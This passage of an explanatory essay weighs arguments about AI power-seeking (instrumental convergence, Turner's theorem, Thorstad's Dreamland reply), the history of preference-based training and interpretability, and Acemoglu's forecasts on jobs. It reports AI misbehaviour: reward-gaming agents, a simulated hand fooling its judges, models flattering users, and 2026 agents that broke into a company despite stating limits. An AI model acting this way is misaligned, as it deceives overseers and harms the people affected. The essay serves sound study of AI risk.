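| **Humanity will lose control completely** | None |
| **That loss will be an existential catastrophe** | Depends partly on what people value |

A chain like this holds only if every step is true. If each claim has an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the whole chain has a 26 per cent chance. At 50 per cent each, the chance is less than 2 per cent.

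Thorstad focuses on the claim that AI will seek power. People usually defend it by pointing out that power helps with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals should all want it. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. Thorstad replies that money would help him with many of his goals too, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Very few people who want money or power want to rule the world. Anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to show that AI systems would want so much power, and care so little about everything else, that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it.

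One argument for this is that people often give AI systems the wrong goals. Researchers once rewarded a simulated agent for seeing few dry tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. Another agent learned to collect keys instead of using them to open chests. Russell imagines a superintelligence that gives everyone tumours because this is the fastest way to test cancer drugs.

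Thorstad accepts that such mistakes happen but doubts that they lead to catastrophes. Many of the examples involve very simple systems, and he expects broader training to make mistakes less likely. When he asked GPT-4o, by then an old model, whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

The 2026 incidents weaken this reply. Thorstad's paper dates from June, before the Hugging Face attack in July. The agents' log showed that a system can state a limit correctly and still cross it, so a model's answer to a moral question is poor evidence of what it will do when a task gets difficult. Acemoglu and Thorstad also disagree about the effect of training, although neither expects superintelligence to take over. Acemoglu thinks companies distort their models further each time they retrain them on another narrow task, whereas Thorstad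 expects training to make dangerous mistakes less likely.

Thorstad's central objection still holds. An agent that breaks into a company to finish a task may have no reason to take over the world, just as an employee who cheats on expenses isn't on the way to staging a coup.

Other researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI will seek power. The best-known attempt is a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or stay on and later settle in any of three other states. If the four states all have different values, shutting down ranks highest in only a quarter of the possible orderings, so most possible goals favour staying on. Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this and conjectured that capable agents would also tend to accumulate resources at others' expense.

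Thorstad answers with a thought experiment he calls Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state with 12 harmless ones, such as counting different numbers of sheep. The agent can move among these states but never leave them. One of the 12 has the highest value in 80 per cent of the rankings of the states. By the same reasoning, most agents would choose to count sheep forever, and engineers would have an easy way to make AI safe.

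This looks like a trick, because a sensible agent would see little difference between counting ten sheep and counting eleven. But anyone who objects this way is now reasoning from what the agent cares about rather than from the number of states. Most rearrangements of a decent person's values would have her robbing people, yet we don't conclude that she was lucky to turn out decent, because her upbringing made those rearrangements unlikely.

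The theorem can't show by itself that real systems will seek power, because whether they do depends on how people train them. Thorstad doesn't claim to have shown that they won't. He wants governments to have an argument as strong as their concern, while Price thinks a fairly small chance of disaster can justify precautions. The break-ins make it harder to be confident that ordinary training produces the right values.

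### What became of early safety research?

AI safety researchers have already achieved more than Dionysus expected of the Gunpowder Safety Committee, although some critics think they have also made the danger worse.

In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, some of them worried about much more powerful systems, published a way to train AI from human preferences. Writing a formula for everything people want is very hard, so the researchers showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which was better. A second program learned to predict the answers, and the robot trained on those predictions. After about 900 comparisons, the robot could do a backflip.

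OpenAI later used a similar method on language models. In 2022 it reported that people preferred answers from a model trained this way to answers from an ordinary model more than a hundred times larger. ChatGPT, released later that year, also used the method. Work that began partly out of concern about systems in the distant future has become a standard way to make today's models follow instructions and refuse many dangerous requests.

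It also made the models much easier to sell. Critics say safety researchers helped start the race they feared, because ChatGPT's success brought in so much money. Paul Christiano, the 2017 paper's first author, has defended the work, arguing in part that companies had other ways to make their models useful. Nobody can test how much the method mattered by rerunning 2022 without it. Similarly, if the Gunpowder Safety Committee had invented a cannon that was less likely to burst, it would have saved many gunners, but armies would also have ordered more cannons.

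The early experiments did expose a weakness that still causes trouble. In one, a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that the people judging it thought it had succeeded. The judges were rewarding what looked good to them, and Acemoglu now makes the same complaint about models that learn to flatter their users. The toy experiment revealed the problem nine years earlier, as Alexander hoped such experiments would, but finding it didn't lead to a reliable fix.

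Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, has also made progress. In 2021 Alexander hoped it would one day reveal whether a powerful AI was hiding its real goals. In 2024 Anthropic researchers found patterns inside one of their models that matched recognisable ideas, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When they strengthened that pattern, the model kept bringing up the bridge. But as Thorstad notes, even current systems are still hard to interpret. Inspectors can find some of what a model represents, but they can't yet certify that it has no hidden goal.

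This record shows that early work on a poorly understood danger can be useful. It doesn't show that the work has made a catastrophe less likely, because we would have to weigh the benefits of better control against any speed-up, and nobody has a good measure of either.

### Were the job losses real?

Acemoglu's near-term warnings about jobs deserve the same scrutiny. Five years after his article, the evidence of harm is stronger but still patchy.

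In August 2026 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement. NDTV Profit's *AI Could Triple Unemployment In Next Decade, Warns Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu* gives a similar account from CBS, in which hiring is weaker and wages are falling in some exposed occupations, such as software development, while overall unemployment is fairly steady.

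Other studies disagree even about whether AI adds or removes jobs. Knuchel (2026), in *Was der «einflussreichste Ökonom der Welt» über KI denkt, gefällt nicht allen*, cites a London School of Economics review of 74 studies whose estimates range from a 20 per cent loss of jobs to a 25 per cent gain. The studies cover different workers, places and uses of AI, so an average would be a poor guide to any particular job. Acemoglu told Fortune that he saw little evidence of wide adoption beyond coding, and that employment in customer service had barely changed.

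His central forecast is mild. He guesses that AI will affect about 5 per cent of jobs over ten years and add roughly 1.5 per cent to GDP, according to Business Today's *‘AI won’t take your job anytime soon’*, though he calls the jobs figure "no more than a guesstimate". Yet he told CBS that American unemployment could triple within a decade in the worst case, which would take a 4 per cent rate to 12 per cent.

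These statements are compatible, because a worst case is supposed to be much worse than the most likely one. But Acemoglu is now asking people to prepare for a severe outcome that he doesn't expect and that hasn't happened. The possibility of such an outcome is a good reason to act, and people who worry about superintelligence have been giving the same reason for years.

His reasons for worrying about jobs have changed too. His 2021 argument depended on AI being mediocre, and he granted that the optimists would have a point if the technology were spectacular. That argument is weaker now that he thinks AI's abilities are real. He now puts more weight on speed. The first phase of the Industrial Revolution took about 80 years, and he thinks AI is changing many industries in one or two years. Workers may not have time to retrain, even if good jobs eventually appear.

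Acemoglu has moved further on superintelligence. In *The AI Safety Debate is All Wrong*, Acemoglu (2024) still argued that safety debates focused people on the wrong issues and that they should ask who controls the technology. After the break-ins he still asked whose interests AI serves, but in the Social Europe article he called preventing rogue superintelligence "the more urgent challenge" and wrote that both problems matter. He still thinks that companies are training their models badly rather than making them too intelligent. But he had told readers to stop worrying about evil superintelligence, and he now wants AI companies to fix their safeguards before anyone relies on the technology.
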